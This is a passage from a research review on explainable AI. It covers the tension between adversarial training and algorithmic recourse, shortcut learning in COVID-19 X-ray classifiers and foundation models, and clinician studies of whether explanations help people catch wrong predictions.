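For each data set, they trained logistic regression models and small neural networks at eight values of ε, from 0 (ordinary training) to 0.3. They then generated recourse with four methods. SCFE follows the gradient of Wachter's expression. C-CHVAE searches a compressed version of the data so that its suggestions resemble real records. Growing Spheres tries random points at different distances until one gets the desired answer. ROAR looks for recourse that will still work if the model changes.

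Krishna and colleagues measured cost as the average Euclidean distance between the original record and the suggested one, and validity as the share of suggestions that produced the desired answer. With neural networks, the distance was always greater for the robust model than for the ordinary one, and the gap grew with ε on all three data sets. Logistic regression showed a similar trend. Validity fell as ε rose, and on average it reached zero above ε = 0.2. Making the networks deeper or wider changed little. On COMPAS, SCFE's suggestions also became less robust as the model became more robust.

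Recourse may exist even when validity is zero. A linear model with at least one non-zero weight will approve somebody if the features can take any value. Krishna and colleagues measured validity with limited computing resources, so the search may have stopped too early.

Another possibility is that the model has become useless. Adversarial training penalises a linear model's weights in proportion to ε, so a large ε can drive them all to zero. The model then gives everyone the same answer, and if that answer is no, nobody has recourse. This could have happened even though accuracy under attack rose with ε in these experiments, because a model that refuses everybody is right about every applicant whose true label is a refusal, and no attack can change its answers. The results at small ε are therefore better evidence of a real trade-off than the collapse at large ε.

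### What the theorems leave open

Krishna and colleagues also prove limits on how much the cost of recourse can differ between the two kinds of model. For a linear model f(x) = w·x + b, we can work out the recommended change exactly. Let ζ = x′ − x be the change, and let m = s − f(x) be the gap between the target and the present score. With the squared Euclidean distance, Wachter's expression becomes

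(w·ζ − m)² + λ‖ζ‖²

At the minimum its derivative is zero, so (w·ζ − m)w + λζ = 0. The change ζ must therefore be a multiple of w. Substituting ζ = c·w gives c = m / (λ + ‖w‖²), and so

ζ = m · w / (λ + ‖w‖²)

The formula printed for linear models has an extra factor of λ in the numerator, which seems to be a mistake. As λ approaches zero, distance stops mattering, so the advice should take the applicant all the way to the target score, but the printed formula gives no change. The appendix uses the form without the extra factor for neural networks, but the error carries over to the limit for linear models.

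Correcting the formula would not settle which model has the higher recourse cost. Under the theorem, the cost on the ordinary model minus the cost on the robust model is at most some number B. The proof in fact shows that this difference lies between −B and B, so the cost could be higher on either model. Krishna and colleagues found that the measured differences stayed within these limits, but that would also be true if robust models lowered the cost of recourse.

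The theorem on validity has a similar weakness. It gives a condition under which recourse should be at least as likely to succeed on the ordinary model as on the robust one. But the proof derives this condition by replacing one side of an inequality with a larger quantity, so a pair of models can meet the condition even when recourse is less likely to succeed on the ordinary model.

If a robust model has smaller weights only because all the weights and the constant b shrank by the same factor, an applicant does not have to change more to be approved. The applicant's distance from the decision boundary is |f(x)| / ‖w‖, and both parts of the fraction shrink equally. For example, if the weights are 0.6 and 0.8 and the applicant's score is −0.5, the distance is 0.5 / 1 = 0.5. Halving the weights and b makes it 0.25 / 0.5, which is still 0.5, and the lender approves exactly the same people as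 before.

| | Original model | Weights and constant halved |
|---|---|---|
| Present score | −0.5 | −0.25 |
| Distance to approval | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Distance to a score of 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| Score after following the advice, with s = 0.2 and λ = 0.25 | 0.06 (approval) | −0.025 (refusal) |

Recourse is equally easy on both models, but a fixed target score makes it look harder on the second, and a fixed λ makes the advice fail. A gradient search such as SCFE could therefore report a trade-off that comes from the scale of the scores. Growing Spheres and C-CHVAE only check whether the decision flips, so the increase they showed in the size of input changes is stronger evidence of a trade-off. SCFE showed the largest differences in the size of these changes on most data sets. Krishna and colleagues suggest that this was because the other two methods used larger samples, but the scale of the scores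 may also have contributed.

The claim that adversarial training makes recourse harder therefore rests on the experiments, which support it fairly well for small models on tabular data. The size of the effect depends on how the search for recourse works.

### Opposite advice for similar people

People also want the advice itself to be robust. *Coverage-Validity-Aware Algorithmic Recourse* (2023) lists three common demands in research: similar people should get comparable advice, the advice should still work if someone carries it out slightly differently, and it should still work if the model changes. The first demand can conflict with giving useful advice at all, however the model was trained.

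Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2022), in *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust*, treat the advice given to a person with features x as a vector φ(x), which has one number per feature and points in the direction of change. They call a method *recourse sensitive* if φ(x) points towards a successful change for every person who has one within reach. The length of φ(x) doesn't matter, except that it can be zero only if the person already has the decision they want or has no successful change within reach. The method is robust if φ is continuous, so the advice doesn't jump between people with nearly identical features.

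A lender with two products shows why a method can't always have both properties. Suppose it offers only small loans of up to 10,000 euros and secured loans of at least 50,000 euros. Let x be the amount requested, scaled so that 10,000 euros is −1, 30,000 is 0 and 50,000 is 1. The lender approves a request when x² ≥ 1, and applicants are willing to change their request by at most 20,000 euros, which is 1 on this scale.

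1. An applicant at 0.9 asks for 48,000 euros and can move anywhere between −0.1 and 1.9. The only approved requests in this range are from 1 upwards, so the advice must be positive.
2. An applicant at −0.9 asks for 12,000 euros. By the same reasoning, the advice must be negative.
3. A continuous function that is negative at −0.9 and positive at 0.9 must be zero somewhere in between.
4. The model refuses the applicant at that point, although one of the two limits is at most 1 away. Advice of zero therefore fails someone who has a way to get a loan.

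Applicants who ask for more than 30,000 euros can reach only the upper limit, and those who ask for less can reach only the lower one, so continuous advice must recommend no change to an applicant who asks for exactly 30,000 euros. The example fits the definitions of Fokkema and colleagues for a classifier with a preferred answer. The applicant's utility is x² − 1, a utility of at least 0 counts as success, and the greatest possible change is 1.

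Fokkema and colleagues' general theorem covers models with any number of features and any limit above zero on how much a person can change. Under mild conditions on what people want and can change, there is some continuous model for which no attribution method is both recourse sensitive and continuous. This doesn't prove that every model has the problem, but they expect it in most non-trivial models, including decision trees, neural networks, and linear models with one squared feature.

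SmoothGrad's averaged gradients are always continuous, but for the score x² they give 2x, which is zero for the applicant in the middle and so gives no direction for change. The nearest counterfactual always gives useful advice, so that advice has to change abruptly somewhere. In the loan example, someone who asks for 30,100 euros is advised to borrow 19,900 more, while someone who asks for 29,900 is advised to borrow 19,900 less.

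Fokkema and colleagues also tested a simple photo checker that accepts a portrait if the squared difference in average brightness between the person and the background is large enough. When the two were about equally bright, the checker rejected the photo, although a darker background would have made it acceptable. LIME, SHAP and the gradient methods all produced flat attribution maps that gave no useful advice.

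### Ways around the theorem

If a lender can't have both useful advice and continuity, Fokkema and colleagues think it should choose useful advice, since the purpose of recourse is to help people. They also discuss several ways to keep some continuity.

One option is to accept abrupt changes in advice in rare cases. For a classifier with a preferred answer, the inputs with more than one nearest counterfactual have zero volume, like the single point at 30,000 euros. But everyone close to such a point has a near neighbour who gets very different advice, and in extreme cases every applicant is close to one.

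Another option is to use a model whose approved region is convex, meaning the straight line between any two approved applicants contains only approved applicants. Every refused applicant then has exactly one nearest approved point, and this point moves smoothly as the applicant's record changes. Linear models meet this condition, but Fokkema and colleagues consider it too restrictive for most uses. The two loan products violate it because the lender refuses a request halfway between two approved ones.

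The lender could also change the form of the explanation, either by describing the decision with more abstract features in which the model is linear or by offering several options instead of one. Offering several options works well in the loan example, because the lender can give every refused applicant the same useful advice to "borrow at most 10,000 euros or at least 50,000". With dozens of features, however, a complete list of options could be too long to use. Fokkema and colleagues call their thoughts on changing the form of explanations preliminary.

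### Advice that expires

Suppose a lender tells an applicant to pay off 2,000 euros of debt, and she takes six months to do it. If the lender has retrained its model in the meantime, the lender may refuse her again. Rawal, Kamar and Lakkaraju (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse in the Wild*, found that model updates after several kinds of distribution shift could invalidate the recourse from leading methods. They also proved a trade-off between how much the recourse requires an applicant to change and the probability that an update will invalidate it. Advice that requires the least change takes the applicant only just past the decision boundary, where a small shift in the boundary can undo the approval.

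ROAR, one of the methods in Krishna's experiments, addresses this by borrowing the idea of adversarial training. Upadhyay, Joshi and Lakkaraju (2021), in *Towards Robust and Reliable Algorithmic Recourse*, introduced it as a search for advice that still works after the worst change to the model within a given range:

min over x′ of [ max over ‖Δ‖ ≤ ρ of loss(f with parameters θ + Δ, at x′) + λ · d(x′, x) ]

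The attacker now changes the model's parameters by Δ instead of the input. For a linear model, a weight change of length ρ can lower the applicant's score by at most ρ‖x′‖. In the earlier model, with weights 0.6 and 0.8, an applicant whose features both start at 1 needs a new score of about 0.2 to withstand a weight change of ρ = 0.1. The applicant's features must therefore move a distance of about 0.7 instead of 0.5. Upadhyay and colleagues proved an upper limit on the extra distance their method requires.

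Applicants may have to change more than necessary to get this protection. *Coverage-Validity-Aware Algorithmic Recourse* points out that the min-max approach assumes the model will then change in the worst way for whatever advice the applicant gets. But lenders retrain models to fit new data, not to thwart a particular applicant. The guarantee also covers only model changes up to ρ, and nobody knows in advance how far the next update will move the model. A lender could avoid both problems by promising to honour its advice for a fixed period, though it would then bear the risk that its old model was wrong.

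### Training a model to give good advice

The methods above search for better advice without changing the model. A lender could instead train the model so that good advice exists. Ross, Lakkaraju and Bastani developed a training method that makes a model easy to push towards approval, so that most people have recourse. For rejections, this is the opposite of adversarial training, which makes decisions harder to change, and it could also make the model easier to game.

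Altmeyer, Buszydlik and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Training*, claim improvements in both explanations and adversarial robustness. During training, their method repeatedly searches for counterfactuals for a sample of the training records and uses them in two ways:

- It compares each finished counterfactual with a real record from the target class, for instance someone who repaid a loan. Training raises the model's approval score for the real record and lowers it for the counterfactual. The two pressures balance out as the counterfactuals become more realistic.
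- It takes an unfinished counterfactual from early in the search, when no feature has changed by more than ε, and trains the model to keep the original answer. These records serve as adversarial examples at almost no extra cost.

Small changes should therefore not affect the answer, though larger, realistic ones may. The method can also protect features that people can't change, such as age. Before comparing the two records, it copies the counterfactual's age into the real one, so that the comparison doesn't train the model to rely on age. Altmeyer and colleagues proved that, under restrictive assumptions about the data, this makes a linear classifier relatively less sensitive to the protected feature.

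They tested the method on small neural networks, using four artificial data sets, four real tabular data sets, and one of handwritten digits. Counterfactuals became significantly more plausible on seven of the nine by their main measure, the average distance to real records in the target class. With protected features, the effort needed for valid recourse fell by an average of 18 percent, but results on the real tabular data varied widely. In the table, age is the protected feature, and each pair of figures shows ordinary training first and counterfactual training second.

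| Data | Change in cost | Searches that found valid recourse | Sensitivity to age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | −4% (not significant) | 99%, 70% | 0.74, 0.48 |
| California housing | −44% | 100%, 100% | 0.05, 0.04 |
| Credit card default | +18% | 100%, 74% | 0.20, 0.00 |
| Give Me Some Credit | −66% | 100%, 97% | 0.16, 0.71 |

The cost figures cover only valid recourse, which leaves out people for whom the search failed. On the Adult data, 30 percent of searches failed after counterfactual training, compared with 1 percent after ordinary training. Altmeyer and colleagues reply that longer searches would find more valid recourse, and that the method is meant to remove low-cost but unrealistic options. That is reasonable, but the average cost could rise once the harder cases are included.

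The largest reduction in the change required for recourse is also hard to attribute to protecting age. It occurred on Give Me Some Credit, a set of loan records, where the model became more sensitive to age and its ordinary accuracy fell substantially. Altmeyer and colleagues suggest that the data may violate their assumptions, that other parts of the training may outweigh the protection, or that their measure of sensitivity may not suit these data. On the credit card records, the protection worked as intended, but recourse required larger changes, probably because realistic changes are larger.

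The evidence on robustness is more consistent. Altmeyer and colleagues attacked the models with the fast gradient sign method and with 40 steps of PGD, at values of ε up to 0.1. On the real data, the accuracy of ordinary networks sometimes dropped almost to zero, while networks with counterfactual training stayed much more accurate. The full method also withstood attacks better than versions that used the counterfactuals in only one of the two ways. But an ordinary network is a weak baseline, and Altmeyer and colleagues say they weren't trying to beat the best robust training methods.

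These results don't overturn Krishna's. Altmeyer and colleagues accept that more plausible counterfactuals generally require larger changes, and average validity also fell in their experiments, from 94 to 91 percent without protected features and from 89 to 83 percent with them. The experiments suggest that a developer can recover some of the lost recourse by steering the model towards features that people can change. This takes extra computing time and careful tuning, and someone has to decide which features people can change. A model that ignores age may still respond to a proxy for age. Education counts as changeable in many data sets, but a poorer applicant may find it much harder to change than a richer one.

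## Can explanations reveal that a model will fail on new data?

Researchers have used explanations to find shortcuts that make models fail at hospitals other than those they were trained on, and in a few cases they have removed a shortcut and measured the improvement. Most of these researchers already had a good idea of what to look for, though, and people who had no such idea were much worse at finding shortcuts.

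Researchers often call it the Clever Hans effect when a model gets the right answer for the wrong reason. Hans was a horse in early twentieth-century Germany that seemed to do arithmetic. According to *Unmasking the Clever Hans effect in AI models*, the psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that the horse was reacting to small changes in its handler's expression and posture. In *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) found a classifier that recognised photographs of horses by a watermark. *Explaining Bayesian Neural Networks* (2021) confirmed the effect on the same collection of photographs, with explanations that highlighted the watermark in one picture and the rider in another.

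The best-known early case in medicine is a pneumonia classifier that had learned to recognise an emergency-room device. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) reported it in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, which used 158,323 chest X-rays from three institutions to test how well such networks work outside the hospitals that supplied their training data.

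### The COVID-19 detectors

In 2020 several groups reported networks that detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays with high accuracy. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2020; final version in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2021), DeGrave, Janizek and Lee suspected that the training data had made the task too easy. Developers had taken the COVID-19 cases from one source and the other patients from another, so any systematic difference between the sources also predicted the diagnosis. DeGrave and colleagues call this near worst-case confounding.

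They rebuilt a data set of this kind. The COVID-19 cases came from a public collection of 408 X-rays from journal figures and websites, and the negative cases came from 112,120 X-rays taken at one American hospital. For comparison, they built a second data set from two collections from the Valencia region of Spain, which they expected to contain fewer shortcuts. They then trained 121-layer networks with the same design as CheXNet on each data set.

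The networks had an AUROC above 0.99 on new X-rays from their own sources. When DeGrave and colleagues tested each kind of network on the other data set, the AUROC fell to 0.76 for one kind and 0.70 for the other. Guessing gives 0.5, so the networks lost roughly half of their advantage over guessing. Using data from a single region did not prevent the drop.

They also tested other explanations for the drop in performance. Simpler networks did no better on data from outside their training sources. Counting Spanish patients as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19 in the X-ray did not help either, so the drop did not come mainly from patients whose lungs looked normal.

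To find out what the networks were using, the team drew saliency maps with expected gradients. This method works like integrated gradients but averages over many reference images (here, COVID-negative X-rays from the training data), so the map doesn't depend on one arbitrary reference. Some maps highlighted the lungs, but many highlighted the letters that mark the patient's left or right side, arrows and other annotations, or the edges of the image. In one positive X-ray the brightest areas were the bottom corners, and in another the map highlighted only the diaphragm.

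A saliency map shows which parts of an image a network's answer is sensitive to, but not how they would have to change to alter that answer. DeGrave and colleagues trained an image generator to turn COVID-negative X-rays into positive-looking ones and back again. Training penalised the generator for failing to restore the original after a round trip, which kept the altered X-ray similar to the real one. The generator changed the cloudiness of the lungs, a genuine sign of COVID-19, but it also frequently added or removed letters and annotations, and it altered the brightness of the borders. The classifiers reliably put the altered X-rays in the opposite class, so the changes were together enough to alter the answer, though this doesn't show how much each one contributed.

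The most convincing test was to edit the suspected features by hand. The side letters had a different style in each source, so the team swapped the letters between a positive and a negative X-ray. On the negative X-ray, the network's predicted probability of COVID-19 rose from about one in a million to about 50 percent. On the positive one, the odds fell by a factor of almost 280, but the probability was still about 99 percent. As a control, the team swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. None lowered the positive score as much as the letter did, and only four raised the negative score as much.

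Shoulders tended to lie higher in the positive X-rays, so they also moved the shoulders of a negative X-ray to the top corners, which raised the probability from about 0.001 percent to just under 1 percent. These figures come from individual X-rays, so they show that the network responded to the letters and the shoulders, but not how much its overall accuracy depended on them. Moving a letter on an image is much easier than testing most counterfactual explanations in medicine. Boge and Mosig point out that researchers can rarely run such tests, because they can't alter a patient's body to match the explanation.

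DeGrave and colleagues did all this after they noticed the flaw in the data, and they report the test on outside X-rays before the maps. Their study is therefore strong evidence that explanations can identify the cause of a failure, but weaker evidence that the maps alone would have revealed the failure. Janizek told the Allen School (2021), the computer science school where the team works, that such a system can seem to behave well on a few X-rays and that the problems only become clear over many.

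### What external validation misses

Testing a model on data from elsewhere can reveal an unsuspected failure, but it doesn't explain the failure. In *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024) report that a COVID-19 classifier had an AUROC of 0.76 on patients from the data set that supplied its training images, but 0.67 on a second set from the same institution, which included patients from almost a year later. To investigate, they retrained the model on the second set, fine-tuned it on that set, penalised large weights, and divided the first set into training and test data in 200 new ways. Experiments like these can show whether an unlucky split or a lack of newer data explains the gap, but not whether the model relied on a letter or a shoulder in the image.

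A good score at another hospital can also be misleading, because some shortcuts work there too. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise a patient's sex, and whether the X-ray beam had entered from the front or the back, at hospitals they hadn't trained on. If more men than women have COVID-19 at both hospitals, recognising men will raise a classifier's score at both without helping it detect the disease. Shoulder position also differed similarly in the American and Spanish data. Part of the 0.76 could therefore come from shortcuts. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that only a minority of the networks' performance came from real signs of disease. That is plausible, but they didn't measure how much of the remaining performance came from signs of disease and how much from shortcuts.

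### Planted shortcuts

Nobody has a full list of the shortcuts in a real data set, so it is hard to tell how many the explanations missed. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, solved this by creating their own shortcuts. They used X-rays of hands (to estimate bone age), X-rays of knees, and photographs of dogs. They added a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to the training images of one class.

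They then verified that the network had learned the shortcut. When they added the shortcut to images that the network had put in other classes, its prediction had to switch to the planted class more than 85 percent of the time. For the normal networks used for comparison, the rate had to be below 10 percent for every shortcut.

For networks that relied on the tag, the ideal heat map of a tagged image highlights only the tag. Adebayo and colleagues measured how closely real maps matched this ideal, on a scale where unrelated images score close to 0 and identical ones score 1. They did the same for normal networks, whose maps should have scored low because these networks ignored the tag. In the table, the score for the network that relied on the tag comes first. Guided backpropagation is a version of the gradient that discards negative signals on the way back through the network.

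| Method | Bone age | Knee | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.65, 0.56 | 0.51, 0.42 | 0.71, 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66, 0.53 | 0.49, 0.48 | 0.76, 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67, 0.46 | 0.47, 0.41 | 0.79, 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81, 0.61 | 0.76, 0.63 | 0.88, 0.81 |

The maps highlighted the tag, but almost as strongly when the network didn't rely on it. On the dog photographs, the plain gradient matched the ideal better for the network that didn't rely on the tag than for the one that did. This fits the BlockMNIST result, in which ordinary networks' gradients highlighted a meaningless square that had almost no effect on the answer. A highlighted tag is therefore a reason to run a test like the letter swap, but it doesn't by itself show that the model relies on the tag. With the blurred background, the maps were unreliable even though the researchers knew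 what they had planted.

To simulate an engineer who doesn't know about the tag, Adebayo and colleagues compared the maps of the two kinds of network on images without a tag. They conclude that the maps give no clear warning. The results for guided backpropagation support this conclusion, since the maps of the two networks had a similarity of 0.64 to 0.75. For the other methods the similarity was only 0.32 to 0.42, mostly within the range they call weak, so those maps did change. But the engineer would struggle to use that change, because she has no normal network for comparison and the image contains no tag for the map to highlight.

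Another method, TCAV, measures how much a prediction depends on a concept that the user defines with example images. It detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested for them, and gave fewer false alarms than the heat maps, but it did poorly on the blur. When the researchers tested only ordinary medical concepts, the results did not differ significantly between the two kinds of network.

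Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, to rate from 1 to 5 whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. Among people who knew nothing about possible shortcuts, the median rating for a defective classifier was 4 without an explanation and 3 with SmoothGrad, TCAV or a list of influential training images. Explanations made people more cautious, but not enough to reject the classifier. The median for the normal classifier was also 3 with the influential training images, so they may have lowered confidence in general. When the researchers warned people about possible shortcuts, the median for the defective classifier fell to 2 with TCAV and stayed at 3 with the other explanations.

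### Why it helps to suspect the shortcut

Part of the difficulty is choosing what to examine. A heat map can highlight a tag only if the image contains one, and Adebayo and colleagues advise users to compute the map for the class that the tag predicts. TCAV requires even more foresight, because users have to supply examples of the concept they suspect.

Their simulated engineer has an unusually hard task, though, because she sees only images without the tag. When the data come from a hospital's own archive, the test set usually includes images with the same shortcut the model learned in training. DeGrave's maps highlighted the side letters on ordinary X-rays, so an engineer who had never thought about the letters could have noticed the pattern by looking through enough maps.

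Shortcuts that don't occupy a distinct part of the image are harder to find this way. DeGrave gives the example of a network that estimates that a patient is elderly and predicts COVID-19 because the disease is more common in older people. Signs of age can appear in the same parts of the X-ray as signs of disease, so a map that highlights the lungs doesn't show which the network used. The blurred background is hard to identify as a shortcut for a similar reason, because a map can highlight part of an image without showing that the network relies on its sharpness.

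Developers can also look for shortcuts in the data before they have a model to explain. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes networks that each test for one image property, such as sharpness or contrast. If one of these networks can tell COVID-19 cases from the rest, a model could use that property as a shortcut. The tests found sharpness and contrast shortcuts in COVIDx, an open-access collection from computer scientists, but neither in three collections curated by medical professionals. This approach also depends on suspicion, because a negative result rules out only the properties that somebody thought to test.

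### Shortcuts in pretrained models

Many developers now start from a foundation model, a large pretrained network that turns an image into a list of numbers, and train only a small classifier on those numbers. A flaw in the foundation model can then spread to every specialised model built on it, as the Berlin research institute BIFOLD points out. In *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (2024, final version 2025), Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues searched for such flaws in networks trained without labels for a particular task.

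Their medical example was PubMedCLIP, a version of the general-purpose model CLIP tuned on radiology images and their captions. They used it to build a COVID-19 classifier, using X-rays from an American hospital and the same public collection of COVID-19 images that DeGrave had used, this time including its negative cases. The classifier's accuracy, averaged over positive and negative X-rays, was 88.6 percent. It made no mistakes on the hospital's X-rays, but it wrongly reported COVID-19 in 10 of the 25 negative test X-rays from the public collection (40 percent).

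To explain the result, Kauffmann and colleagues examined which images PubMedCLIP treats as similar. The similarity of two images x and x′ is the sum of the products of their numbers Φₖ. A method called BiLRP divides it among pairs of regions, one from each image:

similarity = Σₖ Φₖ(x) · Φₖ(x′)

BiLRP = Σₖ LRP(Φₖ(x)) ⊗ LRP(Φₖ(x′))

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) traces each number back through the network to the image regions that produced it. The symbol ⊗ means multiplying every region's share in one image by every region's share in the other. Suppose one of the numbers is 2 for both X-rays, with 1.5 coming from printed text and 0.5 from the lungs. The product adds 4 to the similarity, of which 2.25 comes from pairing text with text, 0.25 from pairing lungs with lungs, and 1.5 from pairing text with lungs.

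In the two pairs of COVID-positive X-rays that Kauffmann and colleagues show, the similarity came from printed text. This would explain the false alarms, since both positive and negative X-rays in the public collection can contain it. Comparing accuracy between the two sources would also have revealed a problem, but only to someone who knew which source each X-ray came from. BiLRP required neither that information nor the diagnoses.

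Kauffmann and colleagues found similar faults in general-purpose models. CLIP matched photographs of garbage trucks partly by a logo in the corner. Researchers had already reported this logo as a shortcut in networks trained with labels, so the team had reason to look for it. Two other models, SimCLR and BarlowTwins, used the truck itself. On photographs of fish, however, all three models responded to people in the picture and made little use of the fish. When the test included only fish photographs with people in them, balanced across the classes, accuracy fell from 82.2 to 78.6 percent for classifiers built on SimCLR and from 83.1 to 75.6 percent for those built on BarlowTwins. It fell by only 2 points for a network trained with labels.

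Kauffmann and colleagues attribute these faults more to the way the models learn than to their data. CLIP learns to match images with captions, and text in an image often helps it do so. SimCLR and BarlowTwins learn to match different crops of the same photograph, which is easier when there is a person in the centre. If this is right, training on more images with the same method would not remove the shortcuts.

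### Repairing the model

Once developers know about a shortcut, they can penalise the model for using it, as "Right for the Right Reasons" does. With φᵢ as the attribution of pixel i, training then solves

min over θ of E [ L(x, y; θ) + λ Σᵢ Aᵢ φᵢ(x)² ]

Here Aᵢ is 1 for a pixel an expert has marked as irrelevant and 0 elsewhere, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Lee's group has developed a related framework called attribution priors. The gains on shifted data can be moderate, as they were when EGAT used hand-marked regions instead of automatic guides.

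The penalty covers only the pixels that somebody marked. In the COVID-19 data, the letters, the shoulders and the borders all helped to separate the two sources, so a network that can no longer use the letters can still rely on the shoulders.

Removing the feature altogether is more direct. Kauffmann and colleagues found the units in an early layer of CLIP that responded most to text and deleted them. They also examined two systems that look for manufacturing defects in product photographs. One, D2Neighbors, compares each photograph with pictures of intact products, and explanations showed that part of its score came from fine detail all over the background. When the researchers switched to a better way of shrinking the photographs, this detail disappeared and the share of defects that the system missed rose from 4 to 26 percent. The other, PatchCore, is more sophisticated and had a milder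 form of the same weakness. The researchers repaired both systems by blurring every image slightly before analysis.

| Model | Shift | Before repair: original, shifted | After repair: original, shifted |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, trucks (accuracy) | A logo on every image | 85.0%, 80.5% | 85.2%, 85.0% |
| D2Neighbors, defects (F1 score) | Smoother resizing | 0.92, 0.80 | 0.94, 0.93 |
| PatchCore, defects (F1 score) | Smoother resizing | 0.92, 0.85 | 0.97, 0.96 |

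The repairs recovered nearly all of the lost accuracy without reducing accuracy on the original images. But the shifts in the table involve exactly the features that the researchers had found and removed, so the results provide little evidence about other changes. Kauffmann and colleagues report no repair of PubMedCLIP, the medical model. Editing a foundation model also affects everyone who uses it. Deleting the units that respond to text helps a truck classifier but could harm an application that has to read labels.

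For X-rays, a common form of removal is to keep only the lungs and discard the rest of the image. Bassi and Attux did this in *Impact of Lung Segmentation on the Diagnosis and Explanation of COVID-19*. Their heat maps agreed with the areas that radiologists consider important, but they still found signs of bias in the data. Differences in sharpness or contrast between sources would remain, because they also affect the lungs.

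Better data can deal with shortcuts that nobody has identified. DeGrave and Janizek told Physics World that each hospital in a study should contribute both positive and negative cases, and that changing the data had made far more difference in their audit than changing the network's design. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* notes that adding more data doesn't necessarily reduce shortcut learning, but that using less biased and more accurately annotated data can. Its software screens large collections and selects X-rays for people to check.

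Some standard statistical remedies fail when data are perfectly confounded, as when every COVID-19 case comes from one source and every other case from another. One popular approach trains a network so that its internal features no longer indicate which source an image came from. But with such data, a network that can't tell the sources apart can't tell the diagnoses apart either. The approach becomes usable if every hospital contributes both kinds of case, though the proportions also matter. If 60 percent of one hospital's X-rays show pneumonia and only 5 percent of another's do, recognising the hospital still helps the network predict the diagnosis.

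## Do explanations help people when the model is wrong?

An engineer who suspects a shortcut can study hundreds of heat maps and edit images to test the suspicion, while a doctor usually has one patient, one prediction and one map. The case for human oversight depends on this being enough for her to notice when the model is wrong. In most experiments it wasn't enough, and people often accepted wrong predictions even when the explanation contained the evidence of the mistake. Explanations helped more when people could check them against the case, or when something else prompted people to think for themselves.

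### A biased model on the ward

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested the assumption on 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. In an online survey, these clinicians reviewed the symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and chest X-rays of nine patients with acute respiratory failure. For each patient, they judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was a cause.

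The clinicians reviewed the first two cases without AI, to measure their own accuracy. For the next six, they saw a model's predictions, three from standard models and three from models the team had deliberately biased. The team randomly assigned clinicians to see the predictions alone (231 people) or with heat maps (226 people). In the last case, a hypothetical colleague gave advice.

The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes one of the biased models, which gave anyone aged 80 or over a high likelihood of pneumonia. The team had trained it to predict age and presented its output as a pneumonia rating. Its heat maps highlighted signs of age outside the lungs, such as low bone density.

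Without AI, the clinicians got 73.0 percent of the diagnoses right. The table shows how much each kind of help changed that figure, in percentage points.

| Help | Change in accuracy | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +0.5 to +5.2 |
| Standard model with heat maps | +4.4 | +2.0 to +6.9 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −15.5 to −7.2 |
| Biased model with heat maps | −9.1 | −13.2 to −4.9 |

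The heat maps recovered about 2.3 of the 11.3 points of accuracy lost to the biased models, a difference that was not statistically significant. The confidence interval runs from −2.7 to 7.2, so the maps may have helped somewhat, but even recovering 7.2 points would have left more than a third of the loss. On the central estimates, a tool with heat maps would lower overall accuracy if more than about a third of its cases were like the biased ones.

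Most of the harm from the biased predictions came from false alarms, in which clinicians diagnosed diseases that the patients didn't have, according to The Hospitalist. Jabbour told the magazine that the team had chosen maps with faults it considered obvious and had expected clinicians to stop relying on the model. The survey differed from real clinical work, and its participants were younger than average. Each saw only three biased predictions, which gave them little chance to learn that the model was unreliable. A radiologist might have read the maps better, but the participants were the kind of clinicians who make the treatment decisions.

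### What other medical studies found

*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviews 51 studies in which health professionals evaluated explanations, including 23 published in 2025. The largest study had 118 participants. Jabbour's experiment was larger, so it isn't among them, and the review offers a separate check on it.

Explanations seem successful by most of the review's measures. They increased trust in 24 of the 33 studies that measured it directly, and diagnosis improved in 23 of 34. But only six studies directly tested whether explanations stop clinicians from accepting wrong predictions. Two found a benefit, two found harm, one found no effect and one had mixed results. In one of the studies that found harm, clinicians accepted the model's predictions 86 percent of the time on cases the researchers had chosen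 because the model got them wrong. In the study with mixed results, explanations made clinicians more confident in both right and wrong predictions.

These six studies are broadly consistent with Jabbour's result, but they are too few and too varied to settle the question. The wider literature is also weak. About two-thirds of the 51 studies included ten or fewer clinicians, and Din and colleagues rated only eight at low risk of bias.

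The 23 favourable results on diagnosis probably overstate what explanations contribute. In one of them, 35 neurosurgeons reading 25 brain scans were 82.5 percent accurate alone, 87.7 percent with the model's prediction, and 88.5 percent when they also had SmoothGrad maps. Nearly all the improvement came from the prediction, and the additional gain with the maps wasn't statistically significant. *Explainable artificial intelligence for trustworthy and human-centric healthcare* (Stan, Stiglic and Juarez, 2026) recommends comparing people with and without explanations while keeping the predictions the same, which isolates the effect of the explanations.

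Clinicians can also ignore a good model. Emergency dispatchers in Copenhagen seem to have ignored many cardiac arrest alerts that came without explanations, and Amann and colleagues, cited by Hildt, suggest that explanations could have increased compliance. A trial in Din's review gives some reason to doubt this. In the trial, 45 emergency physicians had an accurate model with Grad-CAM heat maps during their normal work, and they didn't change their diagnoses.

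### Why an accurate model hides the problem

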